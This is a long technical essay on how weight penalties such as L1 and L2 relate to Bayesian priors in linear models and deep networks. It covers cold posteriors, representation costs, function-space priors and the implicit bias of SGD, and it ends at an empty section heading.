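Using squared error doesn't imply a particular belief about the noise either. Gribonval and Nikolova extended the result to other kinds of noise, including a single count with Poisson noise, where the posterior mean again minimises squared error plus a suitable penalty. They warn against a "reverse reading" of penalised objectives. People choose the L1 penalty mainly because they expect a few large coefficients and many small ones. In compressed measurement problems, the L1-penalised solution approximates the posterior mean better under a heavy-tailed prior than under a Laplace prior.

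Changing the noise level can distinguish a posterior mode from a posterior mean. A prior belief about the weights should not change when the measuring instrument gets noisier. In MAP estimation the penalty also stays fixed, and only the weight on squared error changes. But Liu (2026) proves in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, a preprint from September, that no single penalty gives the posterior mean at two different noise variances if the prior confines the signal to a bounded region and does not put all its probability on one point.

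Suppose the signal is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. For an observation y with noise variance t, the posterior mean is tanh(y/t). The penalty that reproduces it is

R(z) = h(z) − z²/(2t), with h(z) = ½[(1 + z) ln(1 + z) + (1 − z) ln(1 − z)]

for z between −1 and 1, and infinite elsewhere. Squared error, (z − y)²/(2t), contributes a term z²/(2t), and the penalty has to cancel it. The cancelling term depends on t, so the penalty for one noise level is wrong at another.

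The error from using one penalty at different noise levels can be small. When Liu applied the penalty for noise variance 2 at noise variance 3, the mean squared error rose by about 0.0026, compared with a signal variance of 1. A compromise penalty added only about 0.0006 at both levels. The theorem also does not cover the Laplace prior, because that prior extends to infinity, but it would cover a Laplace prior cut off at any finite bound. The problem does not arise for Gaussian priors, because one quadratic penalty gives their posterior mean at every noise level.

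### A dispute over maps of the early universe

Cosmologists and signal-processing researchers have argued over the same inference in a case with a well-supported prior. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe, and our galaxy hides part of it. Researchers fill the gap by writing the map as a sum of standard patterns on the sphere, called spherical harmonics, and estimating how much of each is present (its coefficient). Sparse inpainting picks the set of coefficients with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the visible sky. In standard theory, however, these coefficients are very nearly Gaussian, with no preferred direction in the sky.

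Critics therefore objected that an L1 penalty assumes the wrong physics. The penalty corresponds to independent Laplace priors on the coefficients, but independent coefficients produce a map with the same statistics in every direction only if they are Gaussian. The critics also considered the L1 norm merely a convenient substitute for counting nonzero coefficients, and pointed out that nobody had proved that inpainting preserves the original map's statistics.

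In *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2018, first released in 2013), Starck, Donoho and colleagues reply that using the penalty does not mean assuming a distribution for any coefficient. The method only requires that a few coefficients be much larger than the rest, which they show is true of nine years of data from the WMAP satellite. Gaussian coefficients with very different variances can also have this property. They accept that there is no proof that the estimate preserves the signal's statistics, but say the same of the Wiener filter, which is the MAP estimate under the Gaussian prior that their critics favour. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, the Gaussian estimate is half the observation, so the estimates have a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Even when the prior is correct, then, MAP estimates do not follow its distribution.

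Their main argument comes from compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If the signal is sparse enough and the measurements are suitably random, minimising the L1 norm recovers it exactly. This works even though the corresponding Laplace prior is plainly false, since it gives exact zeros no probability.

The posterior mode can recover the true weights exactly when the posterior mean under the same prior does not. Suppose the true weights are (0, 2) and the only measurement, taken without noise, is w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. Among the pairs that satisfy this equation, (0, 2) has the smallest L1 norm, so the mode under a Laplace prior is exactly right, while the posterior mean is about (0.95, 1.53). The mode's success still depends on the true weights and the measurement. If the true weights had been (4, 0), the measurement would have been the same, and the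 L1 penalty would have wrongly given (0, 2).

In *Sparse Inpainting and Isotropy* (2013), Feeney, Marinucci and colleagues tested what inpainting does to maps. They simulated 100,000 Gaussian maps with no preferred direction, hid a strip around the equator and filled it in with the L1 method. They then measured how heavy-tailed the map values were at each latitude. Under a Laplace prior, values at the north pole should have the heavy tails of a Laplace distribution, because only one coefficient contributes there at each angular scale. Elsewhere several coefficients add up, which should bring the values closer to Gaussian.

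The inpainted maps had a weaker version of this pattern. The distortion reached about 25% of the value expected for Gaussian maps when the strip covered half the sky, and 3–4% with a 20-degree strip. It peaked at the pole, far from the hidden region. Wiener-filtered maps had no significant distortion. The simulations had low resolution and no instrument noise, so the effect on real analyses remained uncertain, but Feeney's team warned that the distortion could produce false evidence of a preferred direction.

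Feeney and colleagues accept that MAP estimation is only one interpretation of the penalty, and they use it as a guide to where distortions might appear. On this evidence, Starck's team is right that a researcher can use an L1 penalty without believing that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. The penalty can still leave traces of that distribution in the result, so interpreting it as a prior is more reliable for predicting an estimate's bias than for inferring what the researcher believed.

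### Cold posteriors in deep networks

For a neural network, averaging over the posterior means drawing many sets of weights from it and averaging their predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested whether this improves on ordinary training. They used gradient steps with added noise to draw the weights from a density proportional to

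exp(−U(w)/T)

where U is the negative log posterior and T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the true posterior. Lowering T leaves the peak where it is and narrows the distribution around it, until at T = 0 only MAP estimates remain. With T = 0.01, the draws are as concentrated as if every example had appeared 100 times and the prior had been raised to the hundredth power.

Averaging at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network, both for classifying CIFAR-10 images and for judging whether film reviews were positive. Colder posteriors did much better. On the images, predictions improved below T = 0.1 and stayed better down to 0.0001, where the average also beat the single network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. They found that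 earlier teams had often used cold posteriors too, in one case because of a programming mistake.

A correct posterior should not need cooling, so the fault must lie in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel's team tested the sampling on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior. Their method agreed closely with a more exact sampler, and T = 1 was best, so their sampling method does not create the need for cooling by itself.

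Later evidence suggests that the cold-posterior effect comes from how the likelihood counts the data. Engineers often train image classifiers on flipped or shifted copies of each image (data augmentation). The copies add some information but are not independent examples, so an ordinary likelihood cannot count them correctly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a more exact sampler without augmentation, and its networks performed well at T = 1, beating conventional training on the same two tasks. Rerunning Wenzel's code without augmentation also removed the effect. These results weaken the claim that deep networks' posteriors are poor in general, but they do little to help engineers who rely on augmentation.

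Another explanation is the way data sets are curated. If a data set keeps an image only when three labellers agree on it, the label represents three votes but enters the likelihood only once. Cooling the posterior partly corrects this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that such curation accounts for only part of the effect, and that it has been hard to determine when the effect appears. The evidence on priors is also mixed, since using data to choose the prior seems to reduce the effect in smaller models but increase it in larger ones.

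By 2024, researchers had turned their attention to underfitting, where the posterior at T = 1 fits even the training data too loosely. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) treats the cold posterior effect as a sign of underfitting and cooling as a fully Bayesian remedy. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines whether the extra confidence can be built into the prior instead.

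In regression with Gaussian noise, cooling can be Bayesian. Dividing U by T gives exactly the posterior for a noise variance of Tσ² and a prior variance of Tη², so using a cold posterior is equivalent to assuming less noise and smaller weights. The penalty strength λ = σ²/η² is the same at every temperature. Two engineers could therefore use the same L2 penalty and obtain the same weights, but disagree greatly about how uncertain those weights are.

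## What a penalty on weights asks of the function a network computes

In a linear model, every weight is a coefficient of the function, so a penalty on the weights is also a penalty on the function. In a deep network, the function depends on products of weights from successive layers, and the same penalty can look quite different when rewritten in terms of the function. The smallest example has one input and two weights in a row:

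f(x) = uvx

The predictions depend only on the product w = uv.

### An L2 penalty that acts as an L1 penalty

Suppose u and v have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1, which match the penalty ½(u² + v²). The pairs (8, 0.5), (4, 1) and (2, 2) all give w = 4, but their penalties are 32.1, 8.5 and 4. In general (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, so

½(u² + v²) ≥ |uv| = |w|

with equality when u and v have the same size. The lowest penalty at which the network can compute wx is therefore |w|. Training with an L2 penalty on the two factors leads to the same function as training with an L1 penalty on w.

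For example, with unit noise and a single observation of 3, the penalised minimum has both factors equal to √2 (or both to −√2), so w = 2, the same value that soft thresholding gives. For an observation of 0.5, both factors are zero. The spred method uses this effect deliberately, but it occurs in any network with two linear layers and an L2 penalty, even if the engineer didn't intend an L1 penalty.

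### One belief, several answers

It would be natural to conclude that Gaussian beliefs about u and v amount to a Laplace belief about w. They don't. To find the density of the product, add up the densities of all the pairs that produce it:

p(w) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−½(u² + w²/u²)) du/|u| = K₀(|w|)/π

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. Far from zero, this density falls roughly as e^(−|w|) divided by the square root of |w|, so its tails resemble those of a Laplace density. Near zero it rises without limit: it is 0.13 at w = 1, 0.77 at 0.1, 1.50 at 0.01 and infinite at 0. When both factors are small, changing them barely changes their product, so a large region of pairs lands very close to w = 0.

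The infinite density causes no trouble for probabilities, since only about 3.6% of draws from this prior fall within 0.01 of zero. But it makes the peak useless. The posterior density of w is the prior density times a likelihood that is positive at zero, so it is infinite there too, and the MAP estimate over w is zero for any data. The table shows three estimates from the same prior, likelihood and observation, with unit noise:

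| Observation | w at the peak over u and v | w at the peak over w | Posterior mean of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 8.94 |

After an observation of 3, the posterior puts only about 0.7% of its probability within 0.01 of zero, even though its density is highest there. Averaging over pairs of factors gives the same posterior mean of w as averaging over their product.

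This happens because a density measures probability per unit of length, and a change of coordinates stretches some lengths more than others. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* If a weight θ has a standard Gaussian prior, its density peaks at zero, but the density of 1/θ peaks where θ is about 1.41 or −1.41. When they trained a linear model with bell-shaped features using θ and then 1/θ, the second version gave a less smooth curve built from more features. They also show that training on (θ − θ₀)³ instead of θ makes any chosen value θ₀ the MAP estimate, whatever the data.

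A penalty therefore corresponds to a prior density only in the coordinates that training uses. In the two-factor model, |w| correctly describes which function the penalty selects, but it is not the negative log of the density that the Gaussian priors imply for w.

### More factors

With L factors instead of two, the same argument, using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, gives a smallest possible penalty of

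(L/2)|w|^(2/L)

Each extra factor makes small products relatively more expensive and large ones cheaper:

| Product w | One factor | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 63 |

*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) trains sparse networks by splitting every weight into several factors and adding an L2 penalty on the factors. The split alone does not change the loss, because infinitely many factorisations give the same network, so the sparsity comes from the penalty.

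Extra factors also break the tie that the L1 penalty leaves between (2, 2) and (4, 0) in the earlier example with two identical inputs. If each input has its own chain of factors, the L2 penalties for (2, 2) and (4, 0) are 4 and 8 with one factor per chain, 4 and 4 with two, and 4.8 and 3.8 with three. The L2 penalty therefore selects the even split in the one-factor model and a single input in the three-factor model. These two models disagree on any new example in which the inputs differ, and the three-factor model's prediction depends on which input training happened to keep.

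Large weights also shrink less. For an observation of 10 and unit noise, three factors give an estimate of about 9.5, compared with 9 for two. But with three or more factors the penalty is no longer convex, and its slope becomes infinite as w approaches zero, so zero is a local minimum for any data. For an observation of 3, there is a better minimum at about 2.2, but gradient steps that start with all three factors close to zero will end at zero. The solution that training finds therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the prior.

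### Layers of linear units

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so two layers in sequence compute W = VU. An L2 penalty on U and V affects the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. According to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014), for a given W, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries of U and V is the trace norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. The penalty therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values and tends to make some of them exactly zero, which lowers the rank of W (the number of nonzero singular values).

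The same L2 penalty on weights can lead to different predictions in networks of different depth. Take a linear network with two inputs and two outputs that multiplies its input by a matrix W, and suppose the data fix three of the four entries of W at 1 but contain nothing about the fourth. If the network has a single layer, a weak L2 penalty sets the missing entry to 0. If it has two layers and at least two hidden units, W is the product of the two layers' weight matrices, and the same penalty on their weights sets the missing entry to 1. This is because the two-layer penalty favours a W with a small trace norm, the sum of its singular values. The trace norm is 2 when the missing entry is 1, since W then has only one nonzero singular value, and √5 (about 2.24) when the entry is 0.

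This kind of sparsity doesn't depend on the choice of axes, unlike the zeros from an ordinary L1 penalty, because rotating the inputs or outputs leaves the singular values unchanged. W can be sparse in this sense even when all its entries are nonzero, as the matrix of ones is.

For L linear layers, the penalty on W becomes proportional to the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L, as *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) recounts. As L grows, each nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank. With 20 layers, singular values of 5 and 0.1 contribute about 1.17 and 0.79. The penalty also depends on how the weights are arranged, so fully connected, convolutional and residual linear networks can have different penalties on the function even when they compute the same class of functions.

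The general name for such a penalty is representation cost, written R(f): the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute the function f. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) states why it matters:

min over weights of [loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)] = min over functions of [loss + λR(f)]

Both sides of the equality cover the same functions, but only the right-hand side shows which ones the penalty favours. The equality assumes that training finds the minimum. It does not involve posterior probability, so it holds even for engineers who have no prior belief.

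### Layers with ReLU units

Most networks put a non-linear function between the layers. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a unit's incoming weights therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0.2 computes the same function as one with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 1, but half the sum of the squared weights is 12.52 for the first and 1 for the second.

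Neyshabur and colleagues used this freedom to prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, an L2 penalty on all the weights is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights alone, provided each hidden unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1. The proof applies the two-factor argument to each hidden unit, with the length of the incoming weight vector in place of u. With several outputs, the L1 penalty becomes the group penalty that removes whole neurons.

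If the network has more hidden units than there are training examples, the problem is also equivalent to choosing from an infinite library of every possible unit, with an L1 penalty on how much of each is used. Some optimal solution then uses at most n + 1 units for n examples. Training may not find that solution, because one unit with outgoing weight 1 incurs the same penalty as two copies of it with outgoing weights of 0.5 each. The units in use can also have dense incoming weights, so weight decay on such a network is no substitute for the weight sparsity that Gao and colleagues imposed.

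Exact formulas are harder to find for deeper ReLU networks, but *Representation Costs in Data Science* reports that some properties of the linear case still hold. In a network with L layers, multiplying a function by c multiplies its representation cost by |c|^(2/L). With ten layers, doubling every output raises the representation cost by only about 15%, while an L2 penalty on a linear model's weights would quadruple.

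### Heavier tails in deeper layers

So far the argument has been about which function has the lowest penalty. One can also draw the weights from their prior and see what the network computes. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved a theorem about these draws. They fixed an input, gave every weight an independent Gaussian prior, and studied the value of a single unit in layer ℓ. The probability that its magnitude exceeds some large number x is at most about

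exp(−x^(2/ℓ)/K)

for some constant K, and no faster rate of decay holds. In their terms, the unit is sub-Weibull with tail parameter ℓ/2. The first layer has Gaussian tails, the second has exponential tails like a Laplace density, and deeper layers have heavier ones. If K were 1 in every layer, the bound for x = 10 would be e⁻¹⁰⁰ in the first layer, e⁻¹⁰ in the second and about e⁻⁴·⁶ in the third. Products of Gaussians cause this, as in the density K₀(|w|)/π.

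The theorem requires an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. The tanh function is bounded, so its outputs cannot have heavy tails. The result also holds for convolutional networks, and draws from a network with 100 layers showed the predicted pattern.

Vladimirova and colleagues interpret the theorem as a penalty on the units, approximately |U|^(2/ℓ) for a unit with value U in layer ℓ. This would give the second layer a lasso penalty and deeper layers penalties that favour sparsity more strongly. The exponent matches the one for a product of L factors, but the theorem describes tails and does not establish sparsity. Exact zeros depend on a penalty's shape at zero, which its tails do not determine. The penalty √(1 + U²), for instance, grows like |U| for large values but is smooth at zero.

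The heavy tails come from a variance that all units in a layer share and that differs greatly from one drawn network to another. Once the values in the previous layer are fixed, each unit in the next layer is a sum of those values multiplied by independent Gaussian weights. Before the activation function, the units in that layer are therefore independent Gaussians with the same variance, so a few units don't dominate the rest, and a wide layer is no sparser than any other Gaussian sample. ReLU sets about half of the units to exactly zero, but it does so in every layer and however wide the prior is.

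The theorem describes one unit at a time, and Vladimirova and colleagues leave the joint distribution of the units open. Training minimises the penalty over weights, so calculating the peak over units instead is another change of coordinates that can change the answer. Their paper also cites earlier proofs that units become Gaussian as layers grow wider, provided the prior variance shrinks to match. The heavy tails then hold less and less of the probability.

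### When rescaling the weights changes nothing

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract the mean from a set of activations and divide by their standard deviation. Multiply the weights just before such a layer by 10, and the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the layer's output stays the same. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, write this property, called scale invariance, as

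L(αu, v) = L(u, v) for every α > 0

where L is the loss, u the weights before the normalisation layer and v all the others.

If u has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation η, a draw from it is η times a draw from a standard Gaussian. The factor η has no effect on the function, so every η gives the same function-space prior. Quadrupling the strength of an L2 penalty on u halves the matching η but leaves the prior over what the network computes unchanged. The data can't be used to choose η either, because MacKay's evidence, the probability of the data under the model as a whole, is the same for every η.

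No MAP estimate exists. The weights (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) give the same loss, but their sums of squares are 25 and 0.0025, and shrinking the weights further always lowers the penalty. The minimum would be at u = 0, where the normalisation layer would divide zero by zero. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which prevents the error but breaks the invariance for extremely small weights.) Averaging predictions over the posterior still works, because the length of u does not affect them.

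Weight decay still affects training here, mainly by changing how far each gradient step turns the weights. Li and colleagues show that too much decay can make training unstable. Halving u quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to u, and beyond a critical point gradient descent becomes unstable. In their experiments, stronger decay led to more pronounced spikes in the training loss for a transformer with 187 million weights, for the image classifier ResNet-50 and for small networks with normalisation. The same small networks without normalisation did not have these spikes, a difference that a prior belief about the function would not predict.

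The invariance covers only some of the weights in a practical network. Output-layer weights, for instance, usually still set the scale of the predictions, so an L2 penalty acts as a real prior on them. When engineers use a single coefficient for the whole network, the penalty is therefore a prior on some weights but only changes the training dynamics of others.

Layer normalisation also changes the tail result, because it standardises each unit against the others in its layer. Among 1,000 units, no standardised value can exceed √999, or about 31.6, so the distribution is bounded. Dividing by the layer's own standard deviation removes the shared random scale that made the tails heavy. Vladimirova and colleagues remark that normalisation leaves the tails unchanged, which cannot be right for layer normalisation.

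### Looking for the most likely function

People seldom have beliefs about individual weights. As *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) points out, what they usually know concerns the output, such as whether it should be smooth, periodic or linear. One remedy keeps the prior on the weights but looks for the most likely function instead of the most likely weights. Qiu and colleagues derived an objective for this, to be maximised over the weights θ:

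ln p(D | θ) + ln p(θ) − ½ ln det J(θ)

The first two terms are those of ordinary MAP estimation. J(θ) is a matrix built from the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs. Its determinant is large where small changes in the weights change the function a lot. In those regions, probability spreads over many different functions, so each function has a lower density.

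One of their examples uses curves of height e^θ, where θ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data arrive, the most likely θ is 0, which gives a height of 1, but the most likely height is e^(−1.44), or about 0.24.

The new objective gives the same function however one parametrises the model. In a test on artificial data, where Qiu's team knew the true prior and noise level, it also gave lower error on new inputs than ordinary MAP estimation. With few examples, ordinary MAP fitted the noise almost perfectly, while the new method left a training error close to the true noise level. But when they assumed ten times too much noise, the extra term outweighed the data and the new method underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP was relatively stable.

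A density over functions also needs a measure of how far apart two functions are, and J(θ) provides one by comparing them on chosen inputs. In an experiment with test inputs from −1 to 1, comparing functions only between −0.1 and 0.1 raised the error. So the most likely function still depends on a choice of coordinates, but engineers can at least base this choice on the inputs they care about.

Symmetries in the network cause a worse problem. In the two-factor model, the most likely function is always zero, because the density of w is infinite there. Qiu and colleagues proved that almost all neural networks have such points. For example, swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function. If the two units have identical weights, raising an outgoing weight of one and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the output either, so the determinant is zero and the density is infinite.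 The objective then has an optimum that doesn't depend on the data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of J(θ) removes these infinities.

The determinant also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of weights. ResNet18 has 11 million weights, so it would need about 10¹⁴ operations for each output and sampled input. Qiu and colleagues replaced the determinant with a term that is faster to compute, which penalises how much the outputs change when one adds small random numbers to the weights. This approximation gave lower error than ordinary MAP estimation on seven of eight small regression data sets. The gains in image classification were slight. A pretrained ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10 went from 96.3% to 96.4% accuracy, though its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They conclude that the distinction matters less without a well-motivated prior.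 They also question how much the dependence on coordinates hurts in practice, since engineers have developed their models and training methods around the standard parametrisations.

### Stating the prior over functions

The other remedy starts from a prior over functions, usually a Gaussian process, under which a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs, so it controls how smooth or periodic the functions are.

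Tran and colleagues show why the weights are a poor place to state such knowledge. When they drew tanh networks with standard Gaussian weights, the functions tended towards horizontal lines as depth increased from two layers to eight. They therefore adjust the weight priors until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from a chosen Gaussian process. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which they can estimate from samples alone. Sampling from the posterior with these adjusted priors improved predictions across many regression and classification tasks. They concede that no theory establishes Gaussian processes as the best target. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) reports closer matches from adjusting the activation functions along with the weight priors.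 Adjusting the activation functions alone was generally not enough.

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, penalise the function directly. A space of functions has infinitely many dimensions and no standard notion of volume, so a density and its peak are undefined. They use a weak mode instead: a function around which a small ball contains at least as much probability as an equally small ball around any other function, in the limit as the balls shrink. For a Gaussian process prior, one finds it by minimising the negative log likelihood plus a squared norm set by the kernel. In practice they calculate the norm from the network's outputs at a finite set of context points:

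½ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f holds the outputs at those points, μ the prior means and Σ the prior covariances. Take two points with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Outputs of (1, 1) have a penalty of 0.53, while outputs of (1, −1) have a penalty of 10, so a function that changes sharply between the two points needs far stronger support from the data. A sum of squares would be the same for both.

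This penalty depends only on outputs, so rescaling weights before a normalisation layer does not change it. For the same reason, it does not define a prior over weights. In the two-factor model, the pairs (2, 2), (4, 1) and (4,000, 0.001) lie on an unbounded curve of pairs with the same penalty, so exp(−penalty) has an infinite integral over u and v. To estimate uncertainty, Cinquin and colleagues therefore replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights and consider only the directions in which the penalty changes. They also leave one step unproven, conjecturing that the best function the network can represent is a weak mode of the posterior restricted to functions it can represent.

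Their method gave better results where they had prior knowledge to put into the kernel, as in many scientific problems, and competitive results on standard tasks. The choice of context points limits what the penalty can impose. If they all lie close to the training data, the penalty does not directly constrain the network's outputs elsewhere.

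## How much of a deep network's bias comes from weight decay

Many functions can fit the same training data, and weight decay is only one influence on which of them a network learns. The architecture and the random starting weights make some functions far more common than others before training begins. Starting from those weights, the optimiser then reaches some solutions more easily than others. Researchers can measure the effect of weight decay by switching it off, and the effect of the optimiser by comparing it with guessing weights at random until the network fits the data.

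### Training with the penalty switched off

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels in place of the real ones. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. A small version of the Inception classifier, with about 1.6 million weights, memorised the labels of all 50,000 training images. It then scored 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

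*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why networks' ability to fit random labels was a problem for classical learning theory. On the classical account, a model does well on new data because it can express only a limited range of functions. But a network limited to simple functions could not have fit random labels, so something else must lead the same network to a good solution when the labels are correct.

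Weight decay was an obvious candidate, so the researchers trained on the correct labels with and without it. They also switched random cropping on and off, a form of data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Cropping and decay | Cropping only | Decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception without normalisation | – | – | 83.0 | 82.0 |
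| Small AlexNet | 81.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.4 | 52.4 |

Removing weight decay lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points and in one case raised it slightly, while removing cropping lowered it by three to four points. Switching architectures changed it by more than 30 points.

Decay mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 59.8% accuracy with no regulariser, 67.2% with decay alone, and 77.8% with decay, augmentation and dropout (which randomly silences units during training). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data. Their results support that wording, but the seven-point gain from decay alone is large.

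There is less evidence on whether decay is sufficient, because most of the random-label runs had it switched off. With decay on, Inception and the fully connected networks still memorised random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, the network memorised 95.2% of random labels without decay and 87.8% with it. These results are consistent with reading decay as a Gaussian prior, which data can override. The priors that engineers normally use are too weak to prevent memorisation in most of these networks.

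### A minimum-norm fit without a penalty

Gradient descent can favour small weights even when the loss doesn't penalise large ones. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct value 5. Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent with a suitably small step size converges to (1, 2), the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

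Gradient descent on half the squared error adds the step size times (5 − prediction) times (1, 2) to the weights. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1 gives:

| Step | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 |

Every step is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero in that direction. The line meets the set of perfect fits at one point, the minimum-norm fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show more generally that gradient descent from zero can only reach weighted sums of the training inputs, and that the only such sum that fits the data is the minimum-norm fit.

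The final weights depend on the starting point. From (3, 0), the same procedure ends at (3.4, 0.8), the perfect fit nearest to (3, 0). Networks start from random weights, and in the linear case the distribution of those weights acts as a prior. Training changes only the part of the weight vector that lies along (1, 2). If both starting weights come from a standard Gaussian, the final weights over many runs therefore follow exactly the posterior for a standard Gaussian prior and a noiseless observation. Training without a penalty samples this posterior, whereas a very weak L2 penalty, given enough time, brings every run close to the posterior's peak at (1, 2).

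Minimum-norm fits can work well on real data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted kernel models, which are linear in a fixed set of features, to the MNIST handwritten digits. With no penalty, the test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets reduced the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Adding an L2 penalty improved neither error. Comparing norms can help to choose between fits that use the same features, but it is a poor guide to which features to use.

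### Gradient descent compared with random guessing

A deep network has no such exact match between training and a posterior. Drawing weights repeatedly from the starting distribution and keeping only the draws that fit the training data would give samples from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the starting distribution. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead adjusts the weights in steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether SGD finds the same functions as such repeated sampling, with the same frequencies.

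They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated the training a million times. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. That still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, about 10³⁰. Randomly drawn networks would practically never fit all 10,000 training images, so they approximated the posterior with the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide network would follow, and took a million samples from it.

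The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most common functions, their frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on clothing images, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several other optimisers. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported a close match on small logical functions, along with possible evidence that SGD sometimes departs from this match. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's main bias is present before training starts.

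Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. They drew random weights instead, which limited them to very small training sets. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 randomly drawn networks that fitted all 16 and trained another 2,000 with SGD. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images and the trained ones 96.3%. Neither weight decay nor augmentation was used, so the gap comes from the optimiser.

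An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues found almost no gap. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the study's starting weights, which were so large that the loss, and with it the gradient, nearly vanished as soon as a network fitted the data. SGD then stopped improving, reaching only 83.6% with those weights. They also found that widening networks helped SGD but not random sampling, while deepening them hurt both about equally. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

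The size of the training set may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Across three architectures and two data sets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. An L2 penalty could not have produced any of this bias, because every setting of these weights has the same sum of squares.

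On this evidence, the architecture accounts for most of the bias when data are plentiful, and the optimiser matters more when they are scarce. But the direct measurements stop at 600 images, and the results for 10,000 rely on the infinite-width approximation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also reports that, within a single low-loss region, popular optimisers do not reach solutions in proportion to the volume those solutions occupy. It endorses only the weaker claim that this proportionality may hold between separate regions.

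The width of a Gaussian prior on the weights has little effect on how much of a network's bias comes from its architecture. As Peleg and Hein point out, rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms changes the size of its outputs but never which class scores highest. Doubling the decay coefficient in such a network therefore narrows the corresponding prior on the weights but does not change the prior over labellings. Random sampling gave similar accuracies whatever the scale of the weights.

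### Decay as a control on step size

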